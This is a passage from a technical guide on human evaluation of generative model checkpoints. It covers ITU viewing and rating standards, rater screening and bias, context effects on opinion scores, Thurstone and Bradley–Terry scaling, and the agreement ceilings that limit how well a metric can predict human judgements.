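| Standard | What it covers | Edition |
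|---|---|---|
| P.800 | Speech, in a laboratory | August 1996 |
| P.808 | Speech, with online listeners | June 2021 |
| P.835 | Speech with background noise or noise removal | July 2026 |
| BS.1534 | Audio of intermediate quality (MUSHRA) | October 2015 |
| BT.500 | Television pictures | May 2023 |
| P.910 | Video for multimedia applications | July 2026 |
| JPEG AIC-3 | Compressed images, from good to lossless | February 2026 |

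BT.500's laboratory setting has dim lighting, dark matte walls and a screen with a peak brightness of 70 to 250 candelas per square metre. Its home setting allows more light. If researchers use a consumer television, they have to switch off sharpening, motion smoothing and other processing, because these could hide a generator's defects or add new ones.

The right viewing distance depends on the resolution. BT.500's design distance puts neighbouring pixels one sixtieth of a degree apart at the viewer's eye. For a picture N pixels high, the distance in picture heights is therefore about

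3,438 / N

This gives 3.2 picture heights for a 1080-line display and 1.6 for a 2160-line one. A generated picture 1,024 pixels high needs about 3.4, if the software displays every pixel. If a web page shrinks the picture to half its height, raters may not be able to see a malformed finger.

BT.500 requires at least 15 observers, and researchers who use fewer should call the study informal. Fora Soft reports that the October 2023 edition of P.910 required at least 24 valid participants per item in a controlled environment and 35 in an uncontrolled one. The July 2026 edition, which ITU released to its members in August, may have changed those figures. All of these numbers are minimums for a standard test, and a study needs more judgements to detect a smaller difference between two checkpoints.

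Raters must have normal eyesight and colour vision, with glasses if necessary. BT.500 also excludes anyone closely involved in developing the system, which rules out the generator's own team. The researchers must choose between experts, who know what the system's faults look like, and ordinary users. Experts will find more defects, but may be bothered by some that users would never notice.

Before the test, raters practise on images outside the test set that show the kinds of impairment to expect. The first session starts with about five dummy items to let raters settle into the task, and the researchers discard those scores. Each session lasts no more than half an hour. Researchers repeat some items in later sessions to check whether raters are consistent.

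### Removing unreliable raters

BT.500 has a rule for excluding raters after the test. For each item, it compares each rater's score with the panel's average. If the scores for that item are roughly normally distributed, a score more than 2 standard deviations from the average is an outlier. Otherwise the limit is √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. The rule removes a rater if more than 5% of their scores are outliers and these are fairly evenly split between too high and too low. It is meant to exclude erratic raters but keep consistently harsh ones, so someone with six high outliers and four low ones could be removed, while someone whose outliers were all low would stay.

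The ITU's outlier screening is weaker than it looks. The ITU restricts it to small panels, such as those with fewer than 20 people, where no score can be 4.5 standard deviations from the average because an extreme score also increases the standard deviation. If 14 people rate a clip 4 and one rates it 1, the odd score is only 3.6 standard deviations from the average. The scores aren't normally distributed, so the 4.5 limit applies and the odd score doesn't count as an outlier.

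Harsh raters do little damage if everybody rates every checkpoint. Suppose a rater's scores are all 0.5 too low. The difference between that rater's scores for two checkpoints is still correct. But if each person rates only some checkpoints, one of them may get more than its share of harsh raters and look worse than it is. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) estimates the bias of rater j as

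b = average of (j's rating of a clip − the other raters' average for that clip)

over all the clips that j rated, and subtracts b from each of j's ratings. That corrects for general leniency. It doesn't correct for a rater who dislikes saturated colour and is therefore harsh only towards the later checkpoints, which may be a real difference in taste.

### Laboratory or crowd

An online panel is cheaper and faster than a laboratory, and its raters can be more like the people who will use the generator, but the researchers lose control of the screen, the headphones and the rater's attention. Naderi and Cutler (2022) developed an open-source version of P.910 for online use that checks raters and their surroundings, equipment and network connection. It also includes gold questions, which have a known answer, and trapping questions, which catch people who aren't following the instructions.

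Gold questions need care in a preference test, because a rater who prefers a glossy picture isn't wrong. A fairer check is a pair from the previous kind of test, such as a portrait before and after someone repainted a hand with an obvious defect. Raters who miss one such pair should be excluded only from a question about defects, unless they miss several.

A test's surroundings may matter less than one would expect. Six laboratories in four countries ran the same audiovisual test, some of them in places such as a cafeteria or a hallway, and got highly repeatable results. The number of participants mattered most. But the clips varied widely in quality, and the differences that people can detect in a noisy cafeteria are probably larger than those between neighbouring checkpoints.

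Crowds can also measure small differences with enough answers and a sensitive method. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) used AIC-3's triplets online, with boosting to make the differences easier to see, and collected 96,200 answers from 459 people about 50 compressed images, or about 1,900 answers per image. A generator without a source image can't use boosting, so a sensible plan is to compare all the checkpoints online and repeat the closest comparisons near the peak in a controlled room.

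### Where generated content doesn't fit

AIC-3 covers only compression distortions, and ISO/IEC equates quality with fidelity to the source. Like VMAF NEG, AIC-3 therefore gives no credit for improving on the source, so it is a poor gold standard for a preference reward such as PickScore.

A second assumption is that the content stays the same. Every codec in a test compresses the same photograph, so differences in scores can be attributed to the codec. Two checkpoints may generate different bicycles from the same prompt, and a rater may prefer one because they like that bicycle more. Starting both from the same random noise can keep the compositions similar until the checkpoints have moved far apart. Otherwise, the test needs many prompts. BT.500 specifies a minimum of four test items when content affects the results, which may be enough for a codec but is far too few for a generator that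 people will use with all kinds of prompts.

Training the raters is also harder. Under BT.500, raters should see the types of impairment in advance, but nobody knows what an optimized generator will get wrong. If the practice items are full of extra fingers, raters may check every hand and overlook an impossible shadow. It is safer for them to practise on outputs from the beginning, middle and end of the optimization, for prompts that aren't in the test, with no faults pointed out.

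Standards bodies are working on human tests for AI-generated media. The Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), in *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)*, argues that a single question about a video's quality has to be split into separate questions about matters such as lip-sync, style, plausibility and fit to the prompt. P.MLS, or ITU's *Quality of speech generated with machine learning techniques* (2025), is a planned standard for panel tests of speech from large pretrained models, due in 2027. Another new project covers judging video against an imperfect source, according to ITU's *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026). China submitted a *Study on Subjective Quality Assessment Methods for AI-Generated Video* (2026) to ITU's broadcasting experts in September. For now, developers have to adapt methods designed for codecs and telephones.

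### The other items in the test

The most serious problem with ratings is that they depend on what else is in the session. People tend to use the whole scale, whatever they are rating. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this with clips from 187 speech systems that listeners had already rated in one large test. They ran four new tests with the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems, using 200 new listeners in all.

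In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems, five of which were recordings of natural speech. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The lowest-ranked system lost 1.28 points, while the largest gain by any system in the new tests was 0.15.

Some of that drop could come from the change of listeners, or from luck in the original ranking. But the same system had already lost 0.89 points in the test of the top 23. Removing the 12 weakest systems lowered its score by about another 0.4 points, and Cooper and Yamagishi had recruited the listeners for both tests in the same way. The stretching wasn't complete, since listeners to the top systems still gave high scores more often than low ones.

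A narrow range also made differences easier to detect. In the original test, only 2 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems differed significantly. When those 11 were tested alone, 25 pairs did, although each system had only slightly more ratings (384 instead of 304). The correlation between the two rankings was just 0.31, mostly because the original test could not reliably rank such similar systems.

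MUSHRA's anchors don't stop scores from depending on the other clips in the test. Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007) found discrepancies of up to 22% in MUSHRA results, which they attributed to the range and spacing of the other items. Cooper and Yamagishi's description of the experiments says that even with identical anchors, scores changed according to whether the test contained more good or more bad clips. In a later review, *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*, Zielinski (2016) concludes that the methods are inherently relative and warns against interpreting a score by the label next to it. A MOS of 4 therefore doesn't show that a checkpoint would be rated "good" in another test.

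Tacotron 2's developers reported a MOS of 4.53 for the speech generator in 2018. Cooper and Yamagishi found later papers that gave it 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The range effect is one possible cause, since listeners had much better systems to compare it with by 2022, but the tests used different listeners, sentences and training data. Three systems from a 2013 competition also lost a full point when researchers retested them with four modern ones, although their order stayed the same.

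### Why two tests don't make one curve

Suppose quality follows the earlier example curve, d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting value at d = 4. In March, a developer tests the starting model and the first two checkpoints, with professional photographs for comparison. In June, the developer tests two later checkpoints together with an older, worse generator. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that raters use the same range of scores in each test, so that the worst item averages 2, the best averages 4.5, and the others fall in between in proportion to their quality.

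| Item | True quality | March MOS | June MOS | MOS if all in one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator | −1 | | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Starting model, d = 0 | 0 | 2.00 | | 2.83 |
| Checkpoint, d = 1 | 0.75 | 2.94 | | 3.46 |
| Checkpoint, d = 2 | 1 | 3.25 | | 3.67 |
| Checkpoint, d = 3 | 0.75 | | 4.50 | 3.46 |
| Checkpoint, d = 4 | 0 | | 3.43 | 2.83 |
| Professional photographs | 2 | 4.50 | | 4.50 |

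Joining the March and June scores gives a curve that peaks at d = 3. The last checkpoint appears to be 1.43 points better than the starting model, although the two are equally good. The developer would train for too long and conclude that overoptimization had done only limited damage. With different comparison items, the error could just as easily make a healthy generator seem to collapse.

If the starting model were also in the June test, it would score 3.43, the same as the last checkpoint, showing that the whole gain had been lost. Subtracting its score from the others would correct for the shift between the tests but not for the stretch. The gains at d = 1 and d = 3 would come out as 0.94 and 1.07, when they should be equal. A second shared item, such as the photographs, would correct the stretch too if raters spread their scores evenly. Zielinski and colleagues' results suggest that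 they don't always, so putting everything in one test is better than any correction.

### Order, loudness, size and wording

If every rater sees the checkpoints in training order, they will always be most tired when they rate the later ones. They may also get used to vivid colours, so that a saturated picture seems less striking near the end. ITU (2015) warns in BS.1116, its standard for small impairments in audio, that playing items in the same order to everyone makes the results ambiguous. If tiredness alone lowered scores by 0.05 with each checkpoint, the fifth would lose 0.2 points relative to the first, which could be mistaken for the start of a real decline. Random orders spread that loss over all the checkpoints, and balanced orders, in which each checkpoint appears equally often in each position, spread it more evenly.

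A speech or music clip can seem better just because it is louder. The trade site Audioholics describes volume as an easy way to skew even a blind comparison. Training on a predictor could change the loudness of a generator's output, so researchers should equalize the level of all clips before the test, as was done for the speech that Cooper and Yamagishi used. If the change in loudness would bother users, researchers should measure it separately.

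For pictures, the equivalent is the size on the screen. BT.500 asks researchers to report the size, make and model of each display because some evidence suggests that size affects scores. Cropping can also raise or lower a checkpoint's score. The AIC-3 studies crop images to 620 × 800 pixels to fit two side by side. This works for compression damage spread over a whole photograph, but cropping a generated picture might remove a local defect, such as a hand with six fingers.

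The wording of the question matters too, as it did for the rankings of faces. Cooper and Yamagishi told listeners that every voice was computer-generated, even though some were human recordings, and labelled the scale from "very bad" to "very good". A test that asked how natural the voices sounded might have produced different scores. Listeners may not see the steps of a scale as equally far apart, and the spacing can change with the language. The same clip can also get a different score when people hear it within a paragraph or a dialogue, and scores from these settings don't necessarily correlate. A generator that will read audiobooks should be tested on passages, because odd intonation may not show up in single sentences.

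### Putting the session together

All of this favors one randomized test that contains every checkpoint. A rater could compare all 15 pairs of the six generator versions for each of seven prompts. At 15 seconds per pair, the 105 comparisons and five warm-up pairs take about 28 minutes, just within BT.500's limit. Other raters get different prompts, so the panel covers many. If the prompts don't fit in one session, each block should contain all the checkpoints for some of the prompts, because blocks with only some of the checkpoints would bring back the problem of March and June.

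Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs for even one prompt, so the comparisons have to be split into blocks. Every block should include the starting model and a few shared checkpoints, to link the blocks and show whether one block's raters behaved differently.

BT.500 recommends including items from the extremes of quality as anchors, because they make ratings more stable from one session to the next. But Cooper and Yamagishi found in their speech experiment that a wide range of quality pushes the ratings of similar systems closer together and hides the differences between them. For single-item ratings, two or three fixed anchors are a reasonable compromise, such as a sample from the starting model, a good photograph or recording, and a sample from a checkpoint far beyond the expected peak. A forced-choice test needs fewer anchors, because the rater compares the two checkpoints directly, and comparisons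 with an obviously bad picture waste time.

Raters shouldn't be able to tell which checkpoint produced an item. File names that contain the training step, a different image format or a slightly longer silence at the start of a clip could reveal it. The left–right position should be random for each pair. If the specification lists several qualities, such as visible defects and overall preference, raters should judge one quality for a whole block before moving on to the next, with equal numbers of raters starting on each.

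The developer should also keep the outputs from every checkpoint, along with the exact instructions and settings. If training produces a new checkpoint after the test, a new group of raters can compare it with the old ones in a fresh session, using the same files.

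## Turning judgements into a quality scale

A session like this gives the developer a table of choices. Suppose 36 of 40 raters prefer the third checkpoint to the starting model, but only 24 of 40 prefer the fifth. To plot quality against optimization distance, the developer has to convert these counts into differences in quality on a scale. The usual methods depend on raters contradicting themselves and one another, because if everyone always picked the better picture, a slight improvement and a large one would both win 40 to 0.

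### From choices to distances

In 1927, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. The same sample of handwriting may look excellent on one occasion and merely good on the next. Impressions of item A vary around an average, μ_A, in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a rater picks whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. The simplest version of the model, Case V, gives every item the same σ and is usually taken to treat the two impressions as independent. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √2·σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

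Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (√2·σ))

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Nobody knows σ, but it only sets the unit. A JND corresponds to a 75% preference, and Φ(0.6745) is 0.75. If a proportion p of raters prefer A, the distance between the two items in JNDs is therefore

q = Φ⁻¹(p) / 0.6745

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), they had independently rediscovered work that Ernst Zermelo documented in 1928. For items with scores u_A and u_B, the chance p of preferring A is exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)), as in PickScore. If A is q JNDs better than B, then p = 1 / (1 + 3^(−q)), so q = log(p / (1 − p)) / log 3. Both models' curves are psychometric functions, which give the chance of an answer for each size of difference.

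| Raters preferring the checkpoint | Thurstone, JND | Bradley–Terry, JND |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 3.45 | 4.18 |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value |

The third checkpoint, preferred to the starting model in 90% of comparisons, is 1.90 JND above it on Thurstone's scale. The fifth, preferred in 60%, is only 0.38 JND above it. The choice between Thurstone's model and a logistic one hardly matters until the result is very lopsided. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) explains that the logistic curve approaches 100% more slowly, so it assigns larger distances to near-unanimous results.

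With several checkpoints, the distances between pairs won't add up exactly, so the analyst looks for the set of scores that makes the whole table of choices most probable. That means maximizing the log-likelihood

Σ c_ij · log F(q_i − q_j)

where c_ij is the number of times raters chose item i over item j, and F is either psychometric function. Only differences matter, so the analyst sets the starting model's score to 0.

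### Unanimous answers

If all 40 raters had preferred the third checkpoint, neither formula would give a finite distance. Under Thurstone's model, the probability of a 40–0 result is 2% if the true distance is 2 JND, 42% if it is 3 JND and 87% if it is 4 JND, and it keeps rising as the distance grows. The result is good evidence that the distance exceeds 2 JND, but it sets no upper limit.

One old fix for a unanimous vote is to move half a vote to the losing side. With 40 raters, the result becomes 39.5 to 0.5, which gives 3.3 JND. With 100 raters it would give 3.8 JND, so a larger panel would make the same checkpoint look better.

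Tsukida and Gupta recommend fitting all the items together instead, which often helps. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) gives an example with three items. The first never beat the third in 30 comparisons, but it beat the second 3 times out of 30, and the second beat the third 7 times out of 30. Those wins limit how far apart the first and third can be, and the best fit puts them a little over 3 JND apart.

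Fitting everything together doesn't always give finite estimates, however. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which dates from 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. If the starting model lost every comparison with every checkpoint, its distance from them still has no finite estimate.

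Regularization solves this by penalizing very large distances. Tsukida and Gupta suggest subtracting half the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood, which pulls the scores towards their average. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that this penalty narrowed the confidence intervals but introduced large errors. Their own penalty uses the distances seen in the rest of the experiment. In 1,000 simulated experiments with neighbouring items 2 JND apart, the unpenalized fit overstated the distances and leaving out unanimous pairs understated them, while their penalty reduced the bias.

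A regularized distance for a unanimous pair still depends heavily on the penalty. It is safer to report the distance as "more than 2 JND" and add a version of intermediate quality to the test.

### Where win rates and ratings flatten

Many studies skip the scale and plot each checkpoint's win rate against the starting model. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so it flattens out just where a study of overoptimization needs detail. Suppose true quality in JNDs is three times the earlier example curve, or 3(d − 0.25d²):

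| d | Quality above start, JND | Win rate against start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 94% |
| 2 | 3.00 | 98% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 94% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |

Between d = 2 and d = 3, quality falls by 0.75 JND, but the win rate drops by only about 4 points, which could be mistaken for noise. If raters compared those two checkpoints directly, 69% would prefer the earlier one. Converting the win rates to JNDs recovers the shape of the curve, but small errors in a win rate near 100% become large errors in distance. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that scaling becomes especially unreliable when items are more than 2 JND apart, so the test needs direct comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints.

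Simple win counts can work well in other settings. Ko and colleagues found a correlation of 0.984 between average win counts and scaled scores, and used the counts. But their data covered a wide range of compression levels, so the high correlation is little evidence that the two measures agree at the top of the scale.

Pooling prompts before the conversion also distorts the result. If a checkpoint wins 98% of comparisons on half the prompts and 52% on the other half, its overall win rate is 75%, which converts to 1 JND. Converting the two halves separately gives 3.04 and 0.07 JND, an average of about 1.6.

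A mean opinion score (MOS) also flattens at high quality, even if raters see the five labels as equally spaced. Suppose impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1, and raters round each impression to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. When true quality rises from 3 to 4, 5 and then 6, the MOS rises from 3.00 to 3.93, 4.62 and 4.93. The gains shrink because more and more ratings are already 5. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) describes standard rating methods as less precise for high-quality images than scales built from paired comparisons.

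Any score that always rises with quality puts the checkpoints in the same order, so flattening doesn't move the peak of a single curve. A developer who only wants the best checkpoint therefore doesn't need equal intervals. Equal intervals are needed to say that half the gain has disappeared, to fit Gao and colleagues' α and β, or to average curves from different prompts.

Ratings can show whether someone likes the items at all, which choices between them can't. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) combines both methods, using ratings against a reference to establish the broad order and paired comparisons to separate items with the same rating.

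### Ties, lapses and side bias

Thurstone's model does not include "no difference" answers. Splitting them equally between the two items is correct if undecided raters would otherwise have guessed at random, but they might still lean slightly towards the better item. Suppose raters declare a tie whenever their two impressions differ by less than 0.7 JND. Splitting the ties then gives an estimate of 0.90 JND for a true distance of 1 JND. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found the same bias in simulations and recommend forced choice. Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, favour allowing "no difference" answers.

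A better analysis gives ties their own parameter, τ. With x = 0.6745(q_A − q_B), the chances are

A preferred: Φ(x − τ)

B preferred: Φ(−x − τ)

and a tie takes the remainder. Cattelan applied this model to a survey in which Viennese students compared universities for a semester abroad. London beat Paris by 186 to 91, with 26 undecided. Splitting the ties and fitting all the universities gave London a 66% chance of winning. The tie model gave London 61%, Paris 28% and no preference 11%, but the universities' scores barely changed. The method matters more when ties are common, as they would be between similar checkpoints.

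Raters also press the wrong button or stop paying attention. If they answer at random in a fraction λ of trials, the chance of preferring A becomes

λ/2 + (1 − λ)·Φ(0.6745q)

If raters answer at random 10% of the time (λ = 10%), no checkpoint can be expected to win more than 95% of its comparisons. An analyst who ignores these lapses would estimate a true distance of 3 JND as 2.2 JND, and one of 0.38 JND as 0.34 JND. Lapses therefore flatten the top of the curve most. Analysts can estimate λ from pairs with an obvious answer, because raters who answer at random get half of them wrong.

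Side bias adds a constant to x when A is on the left and subtracts it when A is on the right. Fang and colleagues compare such effects to home advantage in sport. If raters choose the left-hand picture 55% of the time when the two are equally good, a checkpoint that always appears on the left gains a false 0.19 JND. If each checkpoint appears equally often on each side, the bias nearly cancels out.

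### When opinions spread

Case V also assumes that impressions vary equally for all items. Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that when they don't, two pairs can have the same preference rate but different distances on the scale. Suppose impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. Suppose also that B is better than A by one of A's standard deviations, and C is better than B by one of B's. Raters prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, but C is 1.5 times as far from B as B is from A.

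Optimization could easily cause this problem by producing a style that some people love and others hate. Suppose two checkpoints are both 1 JND better than the starting model on average. If impressions of the later one vary twice as much, its win rate against the starting model is 67% instead of 75%, and Case V places it only 0.63 JND above the start. The developer would wrongly report that quality had fallen between the two checkpoints, because people disagreed more about the later one.

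Thurstone thought it safe to assume a normal distribution for a group unless it was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Reymond and colleagues' students were split in this way over saturated colour. A fuller version of the model estimates a separate spread for each item, which requires at least four items. If the raters fall into two groups, fitting a separate scale for each group is more informative.

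### Circular preferences

A single scale requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Consider three checkpoints: an early one that is faithful to the prompt, a middle one that is sharper and a late one that is more colourful. From best to worst, a third of the raters rank them sharp, faithful, colourful; another third rank them faithful, colourful, sharp; and the rest rank them colourful, sharp, faithful. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds of the panel prefer sharp to faithful, two-thirds prefer faithful to colourful, and two-thirds prefer colourful to sharp.

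A developer who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would see two improvements of 0.64 JND each and report a total gain of 1.28 JND. A direct comparison would show the last checkpoint losing to the first by 0.64 JND. A scale fitted to all three comparisons gives every checkpoint the same score, so it wrongly predicts 50% for every pair.

One person can also have circular preferences. Cattelan notes that this can happen systematically when items differ in several respects and a different one decides each comparison. To check individual raters, *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) uses a coefficient of consistency. For an even number of items n, it is

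ζ = 1 − 24c / (n³ − 4n)

where c is the number of circular triples in one rater's answers. Six generator versions make 20 triples. Random answers make a quarter of them circular on average, so c is about 5 and ζ about 0.38. A perfectly consistent rater has a ζ of 1. A low value may just mean that the items are too similar to tell apart, and a high one doesn't rule out a circle in the panel's majority votes, as the three groups show.

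The panel needs its own check, and a single scale can fail without a complete circle. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the middle checkpoint to the early one, 71% prefer the late one to the middle one, and 58% prefer the late one to the early one. Those are distances of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 JND. On a single scale, the third should equal the sum of the first two, 1.8. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) separates such results into a part that fits a scale and a part that runs in a circle:

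| Comparison | Measured, JND | Part that fits a scale | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle over early | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late over middle | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Late over early | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

On the fitted scale, quality rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, so training seems to have helped throughout. But quality measured directly against the early checkpoint, using the same answers, rises to 1.0 and then falls to 0.3, which suggests overoptimization.

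These results violate strong stochastic transitivity, which both Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model require. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. Here the third margin should be at least 75% but is only 58%. Small violations also occur by chance, and Fang and colleagues cite formal tests for telling chance violations from real ones.

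One dimension is often enough, as it seemed to be for Ko and colleagues' three questions. But a scale that works for increasing amounts of one distortion may not work for a mixture. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* warns that its more general triplet method, which relies on a single scale, no longer applies when different distortions of the same image are mixed. A generator that first gains sharpness and then colour is closer to a mixture.

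If the check fails, the study should publish the full table of win rates and fit separate scales for separate questions, such as fidelity and colour. Two-dimensional models exist, but Cattelan notes that they don't provide a final ranking. Checkpoints can always be ranked by their average win rate against all the others, but adding or removing a checkpoint can change the order. A developer deciding whether to replace the current generator can rely on a checkpoint's direct comparison with it, without claiming that one checkpoint is the best overall.

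### What a JND is worth

The word "noticeable" is misleading for preferences. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe a blurred picture and a noisy one that look nothing alike but seem equally degraded. Raters would split evenly over which is better, so the distance between the two pictures on the quality scale is zero. They therefore prefer the name "just objectionable difference" for the 75% unit. Jenadeleh and colleagues argue that visibility alone is also a poor basis for a quality scale, because data on when people first notice a distortion can't give reliable estimates of quality above or below that threshold.

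Even a sound scale measures how consistently people prefer one item to another, not how strongly. Suppose one checkpoint makes every picture slightly soft, and 95% of raters prefer the sharper original. That is a loss of 2.4 JND, though many users might never complain. Another checkpoint matches the original except that one picture in ten has an extra arm and always loses. Its win rate is 45%, a loss of only 0.19 JND.

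Psychologists have long argued about this step. Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics in the nineteenth century, treated every just noticeable difference (JND) in a sensation as equally large. S. S. Stevens later objected that how easily people confuse two stimuli is a poor measure of how strong each seems, and asked people to estimate the strength directly. Thurstone himself called his scale "at best an artificial construct". In *The Measurement of Value*, he conceded that the unit was "frankly subjective" but stressed that the method allows formal checks of consistency. Those checks can show that a single scale doesn't fit, but not that a JND matters as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

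Some evidence suggests that these distances reflect more than the order of the items. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk cite an experiment in which scaled scores followed direct ratings more closely than vote counts did. This is only partial support, because the steps between ratings are also unequal.

Difference scaling addresses Stevens's objection more directly. Raters see two pairs of items and say which pair differs more, so the scale is based on how large the differences look rather than on how often raters confuse the items. *The Value of Relative Quality in Video Delivery* uses this method to measure how video quality falls as compression increases. The method works over a wider range than ordinary paired comparisons. However, it doesn't measure how much a difference bothers viewers, and even a difference that looks large can be one they don't mind.

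Measuring how much people care requires a separate question, such as whether they would use the picture or throw it away. The loss of 0.19 JND for the checkpoint with the extra arms could then appear beside a rejection rate of 10%.

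## Rater agreement and the limit it sets

A preference scale needs raters who sometimes disagree, but their disagreement also limits how well any metric can predict their answers. When two people choose different pictures from the same pair, even a perfect judge model can match only one of them. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how often raters agree.

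### Measuring agreement

Researchers use several statistics for agreement, and each answers a different question:

| Statistic | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do two raters give the same answer? |
| Cohen's kappa | How far do two particular raters agree beyond chance? |
| Fleiss' kappa | How far do the members of a larger group agree beyond chance, on average? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How far do raters agree beyond chance if some answers are missing, or if some disagreements are bigger than others? |
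| Intraclass correlation | How much of the variation in numerical ratings comes from the items and not from the raters? |
| Split-half reliability | How similar are the results from two halves of the panel? |

Raw agreement includes lucky matches. Two raters who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the raw agreement, and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Suppose two raters check two sets of 100 pictures for visible defects:

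| | Defects common | Defects rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both see a defect | 45 | 2 |
| Neither sees a defect | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first rater sees one | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater sees one | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The raters disagree on ten pictures in each set. But in the second set, at least one rater reports a defect in only 12 pictures, and both report it in only two. Raw agreement obscures how rarely they agree that a defect is present, because nearly all the matches are on pictures in which neither reported one.

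Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how the analyst labels the answers. Suppose two raters compare a new checkpoint with an old one on 100 prompts. Both prefer the new one on 70 prompts, both prefer the old one on 10, and they disagree on 20. If the analyst records each answer as "new" or "old", chance agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.38. If the analyst records "left" or "right" and the sides were random, chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is 0.60, although the raters' preferences are the same. A study should report raw agreement, kappa and the labels used.

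Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It suits rating scales because the analyst can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Split-half reliability measures panels half the size of the real one, so it understates the full panel's reliability. If the average ratings from the two halves have a correlation of r, the usual estimate for the full panel is 2r / (1 + r).

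### The agreement ceiling

The agreement ceiling is the best score a perfect predictor could reach against a given set of human judgements. For forced choices, suppose each pair has a consensus favourite, which each rater independently picks with probability q. Two raters agree if both pick it or neither does:

A = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If raters agree 65% of the time, the probability q that a single rater picks the consensus favourite is about 0.77. A predictor that always picks the consensus favourite would therefore match a single rater 77% of the time. A majority of three raters picks the favourite with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 87%, and a majority of nine does so 97% of the time. So the same predictor can score 77% or 97%, depending only on how many people labelled each test pair.

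These figures are upper limits because they assume that all pairs are equally difficult. At the other extreme, everyone agrees on 30% of the pairs and opinion divides evenly on the rest. Raters again agree 65% of the time, but a perfect predictor also scores 65%. Larger panels don't raise this score, because the majority on an evenly divided pair is random. When raters agree 65% of the time, the highest possible score against a single rater is therefore between 65% and 77%. Collecting several answers per pair narrows this range by showing which pairs divide people evenly.

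Some studies treat the agreement between people as the ceiling, which can set it too low. *UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to predict which of two street scenes people would find safer, livelier or more beautiful. On safety, the predictions matched people's answers 81.8% of the time. Two halves of the human panel agreed 81.6% of the time, and the researchers suggested that the category was "fully solved within the noise margin". But both halves are noisy, so a perfect predictor could match one half more often than the halves match each other, up to about 90% of the time by the formula for two possible answers. The test also had only 49 safety pairs, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be between 69% and 92%.

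*NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests whether image generators obey prompts that say what to leave out, avoids this mistake. Three annotators labelled each of 600 images. To get a human score, the researchers compared each annotator with the majority of the other two, which gave a kappa of 0.656, but they compared automatic evaluators with the majority of all three. They warn that an evaluator that scores above 0.656 isn't necessarily more reliable than a person, because the human score was measured against a noisier target. If a coin toss settles disagreements, a majority of two picks the favourite no more often than one rater does. With q at 0.77, one rater would match that majority 65% of the time, while a perfect evaluator would match the majority of three 87% of the time.

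### A ceiling for average ratings

Speech studies usually report the correlation between a predictor's scores and the panel's average ratings. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, worked out the ceiling for that correlation. Let Y be an item's average rating from the panel, and let Ŷ be the average it would get from an unlimited supply of similar raters. A perfect predictor outputs Ŷ. The variance of Y across items has two parts, the real differences between items and the noise left in each average:

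Var(Y) = Var(Ŷ) + average noise

The correlation between Ŷ and Y is then

ρ-Perfect = √(Var(Ŷ) / Var(Y))

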